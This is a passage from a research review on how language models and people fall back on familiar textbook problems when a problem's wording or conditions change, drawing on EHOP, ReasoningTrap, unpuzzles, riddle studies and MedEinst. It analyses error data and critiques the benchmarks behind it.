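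The 15 may not include every imported condition. Suppose a program for the travelling purchaser problem requires exactly one arrival at each market, when it should require one only at markets on the route. A reader could call this an added requirement or an incorrect version of a necessary constraint. The second description would put it among the 136.

The evidence that language models mostly omit constraints is mixed. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested models on calendars, trips, meetings and logic puzzles, and classified 80 examples from Qwen3 and GPT-5 by hand. Their introduction and conclusion emphasise missing constraints, but their detailed analysis finds these much less common than wrongly defined ones, which made up 95% of Qwen3's errors of meaning. One program, for instance, set a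 meeting time to 9:16 instead of 9:18, which looks like a misread number rather than a condition from a template. They sorted errors into missing constraints, wrong constraints and wrong use of the solver, so an added constraint had no category of its own.

Omissions are more prominent in *Opt-Verifier*, where missing constraints account for 37.3% of errors on one collection of problems and 20.0% on another. *FrontierOR* (2026), which tests programs for large-scale optimisation, lists omitted capacity and flow constraints as typical mistakes. It also covers a newer model than the audit did. Errors in specifying constraints made up the largest share of Claude Opus 4.6's errors (39.1%), while faulty implementation made up the largest share of Claude Fable 5's (32.0%). This may mean that newer models formalise problems better, but the figures are not error rates. The constraint category also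 combines all constraint errors, so it cannot show whether imported conditions have become rarer.

Missing and added conditions can be hard to tell apart in principle as well. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting errors in optimisation models, lists as faults both "fabricated" index sets (categories of items that the problem does not contain) and missing default business rules. A language model can therefore be at fault for adding an unstated condition or for omitting one, depending on what a competent reader would take for granted.

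*OPT-Engine* (2026) tested this indirectly by adding simple constraints to standard problem types without changing the type. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 fell across the problem types, while changes to the objective had almost no effect. We would expect this result if the model retrieved a template and lost the added constraints, but also if every extra constraint is one more thing to get wrong. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

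In *Know Your Limits* (2026), language models translated legal texts into logic and often introduced assumptions that the texts did not support, such as obligations that survive the end of a contract. A conclusion could then appear to follow from the document when it depended on an added assumption. The researchers call this *scope laundering* and rank it among the more prevalent failures in their analysis. Survival clauses are common in contracts, so the models may have drawn these assumptions from a template, but they could also have invented them for the case at hand.

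## How names and wording trigger recognition

The audit found textbook conditions in finished programs, but a program does not show which words in the specification triggered the template. Researchers can test this by keeping a problem's mathematics fixed and changing its description. They have varied the story, technical vocabulary, problem name, and single words such as "maximise". These experiments mostly measure how many answers or formal models are correct, so they usually provide only indirect evidence about imported conditions.

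### People recognise problems by their stories

Psychologists have documented a similar habit in people. *From Words to Equations* (Hinsley, Hayes and Simon, 1977) reports five experiments with algebra word problems. People agreed on how to sort the problems into types, and more than half of the listeners had chosen a type after hearing less than a fifth of the text. Some needed only the words "a river steamer" to predict a question about travelling upstream and downstream.

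Blessing (1992), in *How Content Affects the Categorization and Problem Solving of Algebra Word Problems*, adds that once people had chosen a problem type, they used what they remembered about it to formulate the problem. Psychologists call this stored knowledge a *schema*, which closely resembles a template. Blessing also points out that every story in the 1977 sorting experiment fitted its problem type, so the experiment could not show what happens when a story suggests the wrong type.

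In *Problem Content Affects the Categorization and Solutions of Problems*, Blessing and Ross (1994) tested graduates of a specialist mathematics and science school on problems that each had three versions with different stories. In one problem, two drivers start 72 and 100 miles from Los Angeles and arrive at the same time. The first drives at 27 miles per hour, and the solver must find the second driver's speed. A neutral version replaces the drivers with archers. In a misleading version, two investors need $72 and $100 more to reach their first thousand and get there at the same time, and the first makes $27 a day. The answer is 37.5 in all three versions, but the investor story suggests a problem about interest.

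Twelve people read the problems one phrase at a time. They needed 29% of the text to identify the problem type when the story fitted it, 55% when the story was neutral and 79% when it was misleading. In 13 of 48 cases with a misleading story, they reached the end without identifying the type. Another 24 people tried to solve the problems and were slower and less accurate when the story was misleading.

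On these simple problems, a fitting story gave no advantage over a neutral one. But when Blessing and Ross added irrelevant facts in a further experiment, the average score was 0.66 with a fitting story and 0.58 with a neutral one. Two algebra experts who talked through their solutions also paid less attention to the irrelevant facts when the story fitted. Recognising the problem type apparently helped people decide what to ignore, which is useful only if the ignored facts are irrelevant.

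### The same problem in everyday words

The closest equivalent for language models is EHOP, a dataset that Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) present in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*. The dataset covers the knapsack problem, the travelling salesman problem and *graph colouring*, which means colouring the nodes of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two connected nodes share a colour.

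Duchnowski and colleagues wrote every instance once in textbook terms and three times as an everyday story. In one colouring story, a teacher splits a class into as few groups as possible without putting friends together. In a knapsack story, the task is to choose which sights to see in Paris in limited time, and in a travelling salesman story, it is to seat delegates around a table with the least tension between neighbours.

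Duchnowski and colleagues also *inverted* each problem. The inverted colouring problem requires different colours for nodes that are not connected. In the inverted knapsack problem, the goal is to find the least valuable set of items that reaches a minimum weight, and in the inverted travelling salesman problem, it is to find the longest route. They adjusted the data so that each inverted instance was mathematically as hard as the original.

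The table shows how often three models found a best solution on the main set of instances. GPT-4o was instructed to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B (in its thinking mode) are *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning without being asked.

| Problem | Model | Textbook | Everyday (average) | Inverted textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | GPT-4o | 60.7% | 54.2% | 1.3% |
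| | DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 97.1% | 38.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 77.3% | 77.6% | 34.7% |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o | 48.0% | 46.2% | 50.7% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7% | 62.4% | 67.3% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 28.7% | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| Travelling salesman | GPT-4o | 31.3% | 29.6% | 17.3% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7% | 22.7% | 28.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 14.7% | 13.8% | 16.7% |

The accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model now of historical interest, fell only slightly with the everyday stories when it worked out the answer itself. When it instead wrote a program for Gurobi, an exact solver, its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 48.9% on the travelling salesman problem and from 56.0% to 12.2% on colouring.

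The colouring figure needs some care because nearly all the programs for one of the three stories failed to run. For the other two stories, 46% and 51% of the answers obeyed the rules but used too many colours, compared with 14% for the textbook version. Gurobi finds the best solution to whatever formal model it receives, so the fault must lie in that model or in GPT-4o's translation of the result back into an answer. An unnecessary constraint or a mistake in how the formal model counts colours would each produce this pattern, and the results do not distinguish between them.

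The reasoning models were not consistently worse on the everyday versions, but the choice of story still affected their accuracy. R1 solved 80.7% of the knapsack instances with one story and 52.0% with another, although the numbers in the problems were the same.

The template fits all these stories exactly, so a model that fails may have missed a useful template, but it cannot have taken a false condition from it. The inverted problems are more revealing because their wording still resembles the textbook problem, but one of its usual assumptions no longer holds.

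### Textbook vocabulary with a changed rule

The inverted colouring prompt still describes a network of nodes, but it requires that "no two unconnected nodes have the same color". This rule differs from the textbook one only in the prefix "un".

One of the smallest instances has four nodes and two connections, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. Under the stated rule, the best answer gives nodes 1 and 2 one colour and nodes 3 and 4 another. The textbook rule would separate 1 from 2 and 3 from 4, for example by giving 1 and 3 the first colour and 2 and 4 the second. This also uses two colours, but nodes 1 and 3 are unconnected, so the stated rule doesn't allow them to share one. A solver that enforced both rules would need four colours, which is permitted but uses two more than necessary.

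GPT-4o broke the stated rule in 90.7% of its answers and used too many colours in only 5.3%. If the textbook rule caused these errors, it mostly replaced the stated rule instead of adding to it. The answers reflect both over-constraint and under-constraint.

Duchnowski and colleagues tested this explanation by rescoring GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems as if the prompt had asked the textbook question. Averaged over the three problems, only 10% of the wrong answers were optimal for the textbook version when GPT-4o reasoned step by step after seeing an example, and 16% when it wrote a Python program for Gurobi. They conclude that the difficulty involves more than misreading a single word.

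The results behind that average differed sharply between problems. Almost none of the wrong answers for knapsack and the travelling salesman were optimal for the textbook version, but for colouring the share was as high as 46.5%. That figure understates the effect, because a model that switches to the textbook problem can still fail to solve it. The last column below therefore shows how often GPT-4o solved the textbook colouring problem when the prompt asked for it. Both columns combine the main instances with a second set, which Duchnowski and colleagues chose because a simple rule of thumb does not solve its instances optimally.

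| How GPT-4o answered | Wrong inverted answers that were optimal for the textbook problem | Textbook problems solved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, after one example | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Step by step, no example | 40.7% | 46.4% |
| Step by step, after one example | 28.6% | 46.0% |
| Python program for Gurobi | 46.5% | 57.6% |
| Model in a solver's file format | 7.1% | 41.2% |

If GPT-4o had always solved the textbook problem by mistake, the two columns should be roughly equal. They are close in the first two rows, fairly close in the fourth and far apart in the last. This suggests GPT-4o often applied the textbook colouring rule, though not with every way of answering. The comparison is approximate because swapping connected and unconnected pairs can make a network easier or harder to colour under the textbook rule.

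The wording may explain why colouring was different. The inverted knapsack prompt repeats the change in several phrases ("worthless items", "least value" and "at least"), and the inverted travelling salesman prompt asks for the longest route. Those changes are harder to overlook than the two-letter prefix in the colouring prompt.

Everyday versions of the inverted colouring problem give better evidence that technical vocabulary helps trigger recognition. Here the teacher wants the groups to have fun, so only friends may share a group. R1 solved between 77% and 87% of these instances, depending on the story, and almost never broke the rule. With the textbook wording of nodes and colours, it solved 38.0% and broke the rule in 49.3% of its answers. When R1 wrote programs for Gurobi, it solved at least 95% with every story but only 51.3% with the textbook wording. GPT-4o also did better with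 the stories, though it still solved fewer than half of the instances.

We would expect this if the textbook vocabulary brought in the textbook rule. But the stories also give a reason for the inverted rule, and the classroom story states it twice. A fairer test would explain the rule just as fully in the language of nodes and colours.

R1's failures on inverted colouring also differed from many of its other failures. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of R1's failed attempts to solve problems without a solver, and in 93 of them it had reached its length limit before settling on an answer. Qwen3's failures on inverted colouring were all answers in an unusable form, so its fall there from 77.3% to 34.7%, though it looks similar to R1's, is not evidence that a reasoning model substitutes the textbook rule.

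### Naming the problem

EHOP's textbook prompts do not name the problems. The knapsack prompt, for instance, mentions only a bag, items, weights and values. R1 nevertheless mentioned the underlying problem, or a closely related term, in about 70% of its reasoning. This is more direct evidence of recognition than that of Wang and colleagues, who inferred recognition from finished code.

R1 did not necessarily follow the template when its output mentioned the textbook problem. The output mentioned that problem in 69% of the inverted textbook instances, often to distinguish it from the problem given. For colouring, the output mentioned the textbook problem in 97% of the everyday instances, and R1 solved nearly all of the everyday instances. The output also mentioned it in every inverted textbook instance, but R1 solved only 38.0% of those. Recognition was common whether R1 succeeded or failed,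 so recognition alone cannot explain the failures.

A separate test put the name in the prompt. Duchnowski and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user thought the task resembled graph colouring, or whichever problem it was based on. When GPT-4o wrote programs for Gurobi, this hint had opposite effects on two versions of colouring:

- On the classroom version, where the template fits, GPT-4o solved 62.7% with the hint. Without it, GPT-4o had solved at most 26% of any everyday colouring version.
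- On the inverted version, where the template does not fit, accuracy fell from 14.7% to 2.7%.

This result illustrates both sides of template retrieval, but the pattern did not extend to the other problems. The hint slightly improved the programs for the inverted travelling salesman problem, from 75.3% to 78.0%. On the ordinary knapsack problem, it lowered GPT-4o's score from 50% to 34% when the model reasoned step by step after seeing an example, even though the name was correct. Duchnowski and colleagues found that in most cases the hint did not close the gap between textbook and other wording.

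### Single words and distracting sentences

EHOP measures answers, and most of its tests do not require a formal model. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, examined the formal models that LLMs write. They took the first ten problems from CSPLib, a public library of constraint problems, and added Sudoku. They gave each problem a new story, then added a sentence meant to distract. Claude 4, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each had one attempt at modelling each version in MiniZinc.

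The table shows how many of the eleven models were correct in Pellegrino and Mauro's judgment. They counted a model as correct if it was clearly an attempt at the intended problem, even if it contained a badly written constraint or did not run.

| Version of the problem | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| New story | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| New story and distracting sentence | 2 | 3 | 5 |

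A single word changed how all three language models formulated a disguised Sudoku problem. In the new story, queens with different garments stand on a nine-by-nine chessboard, and queens with the same garment can attack each other. All three still produced the usual Sudoku formulation, and GPT-4 mentioned the resemblance. When Pellegrino and Mauro changed the request to ask to "maximise" the garments on the board, all three wrote an optimisation model, although Sudoku only requires a valid grid. Adding a sentence about minimising unused space had the same effect on a problem about fitting squares into a larger square.

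These errors are less serious than they appear in the table. Pellegrino and Mauro judged the models against the original problem, but the distracting sentence had arguably changed it. If a user asks a program to maximise something, a program that does so is following the request. A well-written optimisation model might even return a correct Sudoku, because a board with the most garments is a full one.

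Their descriptions of the formal models show where the extra conditions seem to have come from:

| Story | Added condition | Added by | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing advertisement panels | Allowance for misaligned cuts | Claude 4, GPT-4 | Distracting sentence |
| Secret visits to law enforcement officers | Balanced workloads | Claude 4, GPT-4 | Distracting sentence |
| Teams of researchers | A mix of research areas | All three | Distracting sentence |
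| Signal beacons along a path | Beacon costs | Claude 4, GPT-4 | Distracting sentence |
| A repetitive rhythm | Balance between two types of beat | Claude 4 | Unclear, perhaps the distracting sentence |
| Paintings in a gallery | A reserved area | Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 | Nothing in the text |
| Paintings in a gallery, no distraction | All paintings are square | GPT-4 | Nothing in the text |

A condition that comes from a distracting sentence has some basis in the specification, so it is not an imported condition. Several such conditions are reasonable readings. In the text about research teams, for example, the coordinator wants each team to be as interdisciplinary as possible, and a human modeller who left that out might have to explain why.

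Only the last two rows clearly lack any basis in the text, and neither has been confirmed to come from a template. GPT-4 could have taken the square shape from a familiar problem about packing squares, or invented it. The study is therefore good evidence that wording changes formal models, but it contains few likely examples of imported conditions.

Pellegrino and Mauro caution that eleven problems are a small sample and that they judged the formal models by hand. They also could not guarantee that the reworded problems were equivalent to the originals or equally difficult. For instance, their rewording of the problem about secret visits removed some redundant calculations. All three language models then left out a constraint, perhaps because those calculations had helped them with the original.

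### When recall supplies the right condition

In this study, recall helped most clearly with car sequencing. A factory must build cars with different options, and the workstations that install those options have limited capacity. The specification requires a certain number of cars of each type. All three language models handled this requirement correctly in the original version. When the factory made knapsacks with different accessories instead, all three replaced the separate requirements for each type with a single total for the whole order.

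The two descriptions are similarly vague about this requirement. Pellegrino and Mauro suggest that the language models interpreted the vague sentence correctly because they were already familiar with the car problem. If so, the template supplied a condition that belonged in the model, like the delivery customer's unstated requirement to visit each address once.

A smaller detail supports this explanation. Both versions describe capacity as a percentage, but Claude 4 and R1 used percentages only in the knapsack version. Pellegrino and Mauro suspect that most published models of car sequencing express capacity differently, and that Claude 4 and R1 followed those models when they recognised the problem.

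"Knapsack" is also the name of a famous problem, so the new story may have both hidden the right template and suggested a wrong one, much as the investors did for Blessing and Ross's participants. When the distracting sentence asked for as many items as possible in each knapsack relative to its size, all three models turned the task into a maximisation problem. That sentence closely resembles the textbook knapsack problem, though the word "maximise" alone could have had the same effect. Rewriting the story to be about bicycles would help separate these explanations.

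Pellegrino and Mauro also tested the language models' recall by giving them the first half of each problem description and asking for the rest. Claude 4 came close to the original for five problems, GPT-4 for four and R1 for six. They take a close match as a sign that the problem was in the training data, but it did not reliably predict how much rewording the problem would affect the formal model. All three language models could complete the descriptions of both Sudoku and car sequencing, yet the new story ruined only the formal models for car sequencing and did not harm those for Sudoku.

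One of these completions shows that a model can reproduce a problem in a stricter form than the original. The *social golfers* problem asks for a schedule in which no two golfers play together more than once. In Claude 4's version, every pair plays together *exactly* once. The original has 32 golfers in groups of four, so each golfer meets three of the other 31 every week. Since 31 is not divisible by three, no schedule could satisfy Claude 4's rule. Claude 4 was filling in missing text, so it did not contradict a specification, but a solver given the same rule would find no solution.

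Recall mattered less when the description included an explicit mathematical definition, which leaves much less for a template to fill in. Three of the problems kept such a definition in every rewording: a number grid with algebraic conditions, a series whose neighbouring notes must cover every interval, and a sequence with a formula for repetitiveness. With the distracting sentences added, eight of the nine formal models for these problems were correct, compared with two of the 24 for the others. The distracting sentences were different for each problem, so the formulas may not fully explain the gap.

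Language models can also work without familiar names when they are given the constraints. In *Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models*, Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider (2024) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to suggest extra constraints that would speed up finished MiniZinc models. They then disguised the problems, turning golfers into zoo animals, or replaced every name with a meaningless label such as "id8". They report that the system continued to perform well. This is evidence against language models depending entirely on remembered names, but GPT-4o and Claude were given a complete formal model and did not need to work out the constraints from a story.

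In one case, recognition protected a model from distraction. The Golomb ruler problem asks for the shortest ruler on which every pair of marks is a different distance apart. Pellegrino and Mauro turned the marks into signal beacons along a path, then mentioned that the beacons could have different ranges and costs. Claude 4 and GPT-4 added costs to their formal models. R1 identified the Golomb ruler, kept its original formal model and got the problem right. It ignored the extra information, as the people in Blessing and Ross's experiment did when they recognised a problem. If the user had cared about the beacons' costs, recognising the problem would have led R1 to the wrong answer.

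## When the familiar problem overrides the stated conditions

The beacon story mentioned costs but did not call for the cheapest layout, so DeepSeek-R1 could reasonably leave them out. A stricter test states a condition outright and checks whether the answer respects it. Duchnowski and colleagues' inverted colouring problem did this, and GPT-4o often seemed to apply the usual colouring rule anyway. Other researchers have built benchmarks by changing famous problems just enough to make the famous answers wrong. Nearly all of these benchmarks require an answer rather than a formal model, so they provide only indirect evidence about imported conditions.

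### The water-jar experiments

Psychologists have also studied this habit in people. In 1942, Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. For example, if the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts and the target is 100 quarts, the solution is to fill the 127-quart jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-quart jar once and the 3-quart jar twice. That leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 quarts.

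Luchins gave people several problems that could all be solved with B − A − 2C, where A, B and C are the jars in the order given. He then gave them some problems that also had a shorter solution, and some that had only the shorter one.

| Jars A, B and C | Target | Result of the practised recipe | Shorter solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
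| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

Most people who had practised the recipe also used it when the target was 20, although they only needed to pour 3 quarts out of a 23-quart jar. Many of them then failed to find any solution when the target was 25. Most people without the practice saw the shorter solution at once. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set. A familiar method keeps people from noticing a better one, or the only one that works.

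The habit gives the right amount in more steps than necessary when the target is 20, but a wrong amount when it is 25. Most tests of language models resemble the second case. But Luchins knew exactly what people had practised, while researchers usually have to guess which problems a language model saw in training.

### Altered competition problems

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built ReasoningTrap, a test set of 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. For the mathematics problems, a language model proposed five variations on each of 220 existing problems, mostly by adding an unusual condition. A second model removed variations that were contradictory or had the same solution as the original, and a human annotator checked the rest. Only 84 of the 1,100 variations remained.

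One puzzle alters Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which each mature pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month and the number of pairs follows the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. The puzzle makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the task of moving a stack of discs between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

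Jang and colleagues describe three forms of overriding:

- **Interpretation overload:** the model considers many readings of a plain condition and drifts between them, sometimes contradicting itself.
- **Input distrust:** the model assumes that the text contains a typing error or a bad translation, and corrects it.
- **Partial instruction attention:** the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

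Qwen3-32B, in its thinking mode, solved 72.8% of the original problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but 29.6% of the altered ones. On MATH500, another problem collection, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 30.6%.

According to Jang and colleagues, the models often understand a condition before they override it. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini judge whether any part of the first 15 paragraphs of each response resembled the correct solution. On the puzzles, 96.3% of Qwen3-32B's responses passed, but only 37.2% ended with the right answer. The test is generous, since a response passes even if the model briefly considers the right solution and then rejects it. Still, the result suggests that many of these errors did not begin with misreading the text.

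They also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then fell steeply. In wrong answers from reasoning models, such paragraphs became more common as the reasoning went on. Wang and colleagues inferred from finished code that a model identifies the problem before reading it, but in these answers the model seems more often to have shifted to the familiar problem after reading the text.

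The mathematics scores need a large correction, though it is hard to say how large. The paper prints six altered mathematics problems with their answer keys, and three of the keys are wrong:

- The key for the equation (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 accepts x = −1, which makes the fraction undefined. The only solution is x = 3.
- Another problem asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) is 1/84.
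- A third asks for the least value of a + b, where b can be any number greater than 1. No least value exists, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

A model could therefore lose marks on these problems by reasoning correctly. Six examples show little about the other 78, but the puzzles are probably better evidence because their answers are much easier to check. Their weakness is that all 80 derive from only ten puzzle ideas.

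### Famous puzzles made trivial, then retold

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, altered 97 well-known puzzles by hand to make the answers obvious, and called the results *unpuzzles*. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The problem is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

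The chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two counts must both be zero, so their difference must have been a multiple of 3 from the start. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

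The unpuzzle begins with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon.

Every model did worse on the unpuzzles, the easy versions, than on the original puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and that of o3, the most accurate model on the unpuzzles, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. Four people then looked for material that the models had wrongly carried over from the original puzzle or its solution. They found some in 38 of o1's 97 answers. In 22 of those 38, o1 gave essentially the original solution and got the unpuzzle wrong.

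Material recalled from the familiar problem did not always lead to a wrong answer. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 worked through the original puzzle's argument about multiples of 3, noticed that it no longer ruled anything out, and correctly answered yes. However, o1 never mentioned that the two equal groups could pair off.

These results alone do not prove that familiarity caused the errors, because the models might have failed these easy problems even without a familiar story. Malek and colleagues therefore gave 64 of the unpuzzles a new story with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. When two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table gives the share of correct answers for seven of the nine models.

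| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle with a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better with the new story, by between 5 and 19 percentage points. Since the logic was the same, the resemblance to the famous puzzle must explain some of the errors, unless the new versions also happened to be more clearly written. (o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted them, and the researchers checked and sometimes edited the drafts.)

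Most models still scored lower on the puzzles with a new story than on the originals. o1 lost 27 points when the puzzles became trivial and regained 9 when the story changed. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes, but models may also still recognize the old puzzle. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice? (2026)* disguised classic probability problems in a similar way, and the stronger models sometimes named the original problem. The 5 to 19 points regained could therefore understate the effect of recognition.

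In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, changing numbers or constraints so that the old answer no longer applied, and tested eleven models on them. They report that the leading models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, three people judged the answers of the six proprietary models. Of these, o3 scored highest at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4%, while GPT-4o scored 29.5%. The five open models, all fairly small, scored between 22% and 50%, and stricter prompts raised their scores by only 5 to 10 points.

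The term *phantom recall* refers to a confident answer that repeats a remembered solution when the puzzle has changed and the solution no longer fits. The accuracy figures count every kind of wrong answer, so o3's 40% error rate is an upper limit on its rate of phantom recall, which could be much lower. The study also has no retold version of the puzzles for comparison, so Malek and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that familiarity itself reduces accuracy.

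### Plain questions phrased as riddles

A riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The traditional answer is that the horse is called Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Sunday to Monday, which leaves nothing to explain. They collected 30 riddles, wrote a plain version of each, and put all 60 questions to nine models ten times. They also gave 100 adults three riddles and three plain questions each.

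The models answered 84.9% of the riddles and 50.7% of the plain questions correctly, while people answered 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the plain questions correctly. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to plain questions, the models had looked for a trick.

To find out which riddles the models remembered, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The last column below shows how often a model came close to the exact text.

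| Model | Riddles correct | Plain questions correct | Riddles recited almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to answer that riddle correctly and the less likely it was to answer the plain version correctly. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that memory of a particular text causes the error. Such memory does not explain every error, because a model that remembers no particular riddle can still look for a trick when the question sounds like a riddle.

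Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered most of the plain questions correctly, for an overall accuracy of 91%. A model can evidently remember the familiar version without using it. Nobody has explained why these two models differ so much.

The comparison between models and people is less fair than it looks. Most participants probably didn't know the riddles, so they had no remembered answer to give by mistake. They solved only half of the riddles, and the researchers excluded the few answers from people who said they knew them. Luchins's experiments suggest that people with a familiar solution in mind would do worse. The participants also saw both kinds of question together, which might have alerted them to the difference, while the models saw each question separately.

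### Larger models and longer reasoning

Evidence from 2025 conflicts on whether these errors disappear when a model has more time to think, as the following scores on altered problems show.

| Test | Models compared | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningTrap puzzles | Qwen3-235B, thinking off and on | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| ReasoningTrap puzzles | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 73.3% | 52.8% |
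| ReasoningTrap puzzles | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| ReasoningTrap puzzles | Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |
| Unpuzzles (64) | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 53% | 36% |
| Unpuzzles (97) | GPT-4o and o3 | 19.6% | 74.2% |
| Phantom Recall variants | GPT-4o and o3 | 29.5% | 59.7% |

The cleanest comparisons switch thinking on and off in the same model, and in those, thinking made no difference or made results worse. The large gains all come from comparing GPT-4o with o3, a newer and generally stronger model, so long reasoning may not have caused them.

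Jang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and made it answer immediately. Its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%, so stopping early is a poor remedy. In contrast, more reasoning effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on the altered MATH500 problems from 26.5% to 38.5%. Longer reasoning apparently gives a model more chances both to replace the stated problem with the familiar one and to catch that mistake.

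On the altered AIME problems, larger Qwen2.5 models did better only up to 7 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 24.6% of the problems, the 7-billion model 51.5%, and the 32-billion model 45.8%. The difference between the two larger models is within the margin of error.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on medical diagnosis, using 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. The two descriptions in each pair are nearly the same, but a few decisive symptoms in the second point to a different disease. A model falls into the trap if it diagnoses the first patient correctly and then gives the second patient the same diagnosis.

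GPT-5 diagnosed the first patient correctly in 54.3% of pairs. In those pairs, it repeated the diagnosis for the second patient 51.9% of the time (the trap rate) and diagnosed the second patient correctly about 29% of the time. The trap rate was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues found no meaningful relation between model size and resistance to the trap across all 17 systems. Qwen3's trap rate was 54.2% with 14 billion parameters, 43.5% with 32 billion and 43.3% with 235 billion.

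The researchers also argue that stronger models become blinder because they have stronger expectations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did combine the best scores on the first patients with high trap rates, but GPT-5 also diagnosed both patients correctly more often than any other model without special scaffolding. A low trap rate doesn't always indicate accurate diagnosis. The medical model Lingshu-7B had one of the lowest, at 36.7%, but got both patients right in only 3.2% of pairs. The researchers also chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally probable, so some models may have repeated a diagnosis because they didn't know which symptom was decisive.

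More recent models seem to make fewer simple mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Images were involved in 73% of the wrong answers. The exam covers elementary tasks in general and doesn't isolate altered versions of famous problems, so it doesn't measure how often models still give the original problem's answer. The results suggest, however, that one correct answer to an altered puzzle is weak evidence that a model will handle the next variant.

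Individual failures of the earlier kind still appeared in 2026. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* included an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors and can then switch. The classic answer is to switch, but in the altered version it is better not to. Several models recommended switching anyway.

### Ambiguous puzzles and suspected typing errors

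Some of these failures may come from flaws in the puzzles. If an altered riddle has two reasonable answers and the key lists only one, a model can be marked wrong for giving the other. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The heat rules out the familiar answer, that the river is frozen. The intended answer is that the dog is bald, which a model could understandably miss. The researchers recognized the problem and rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants. This one now asks which is more likely, a frozen river or a bald dog.

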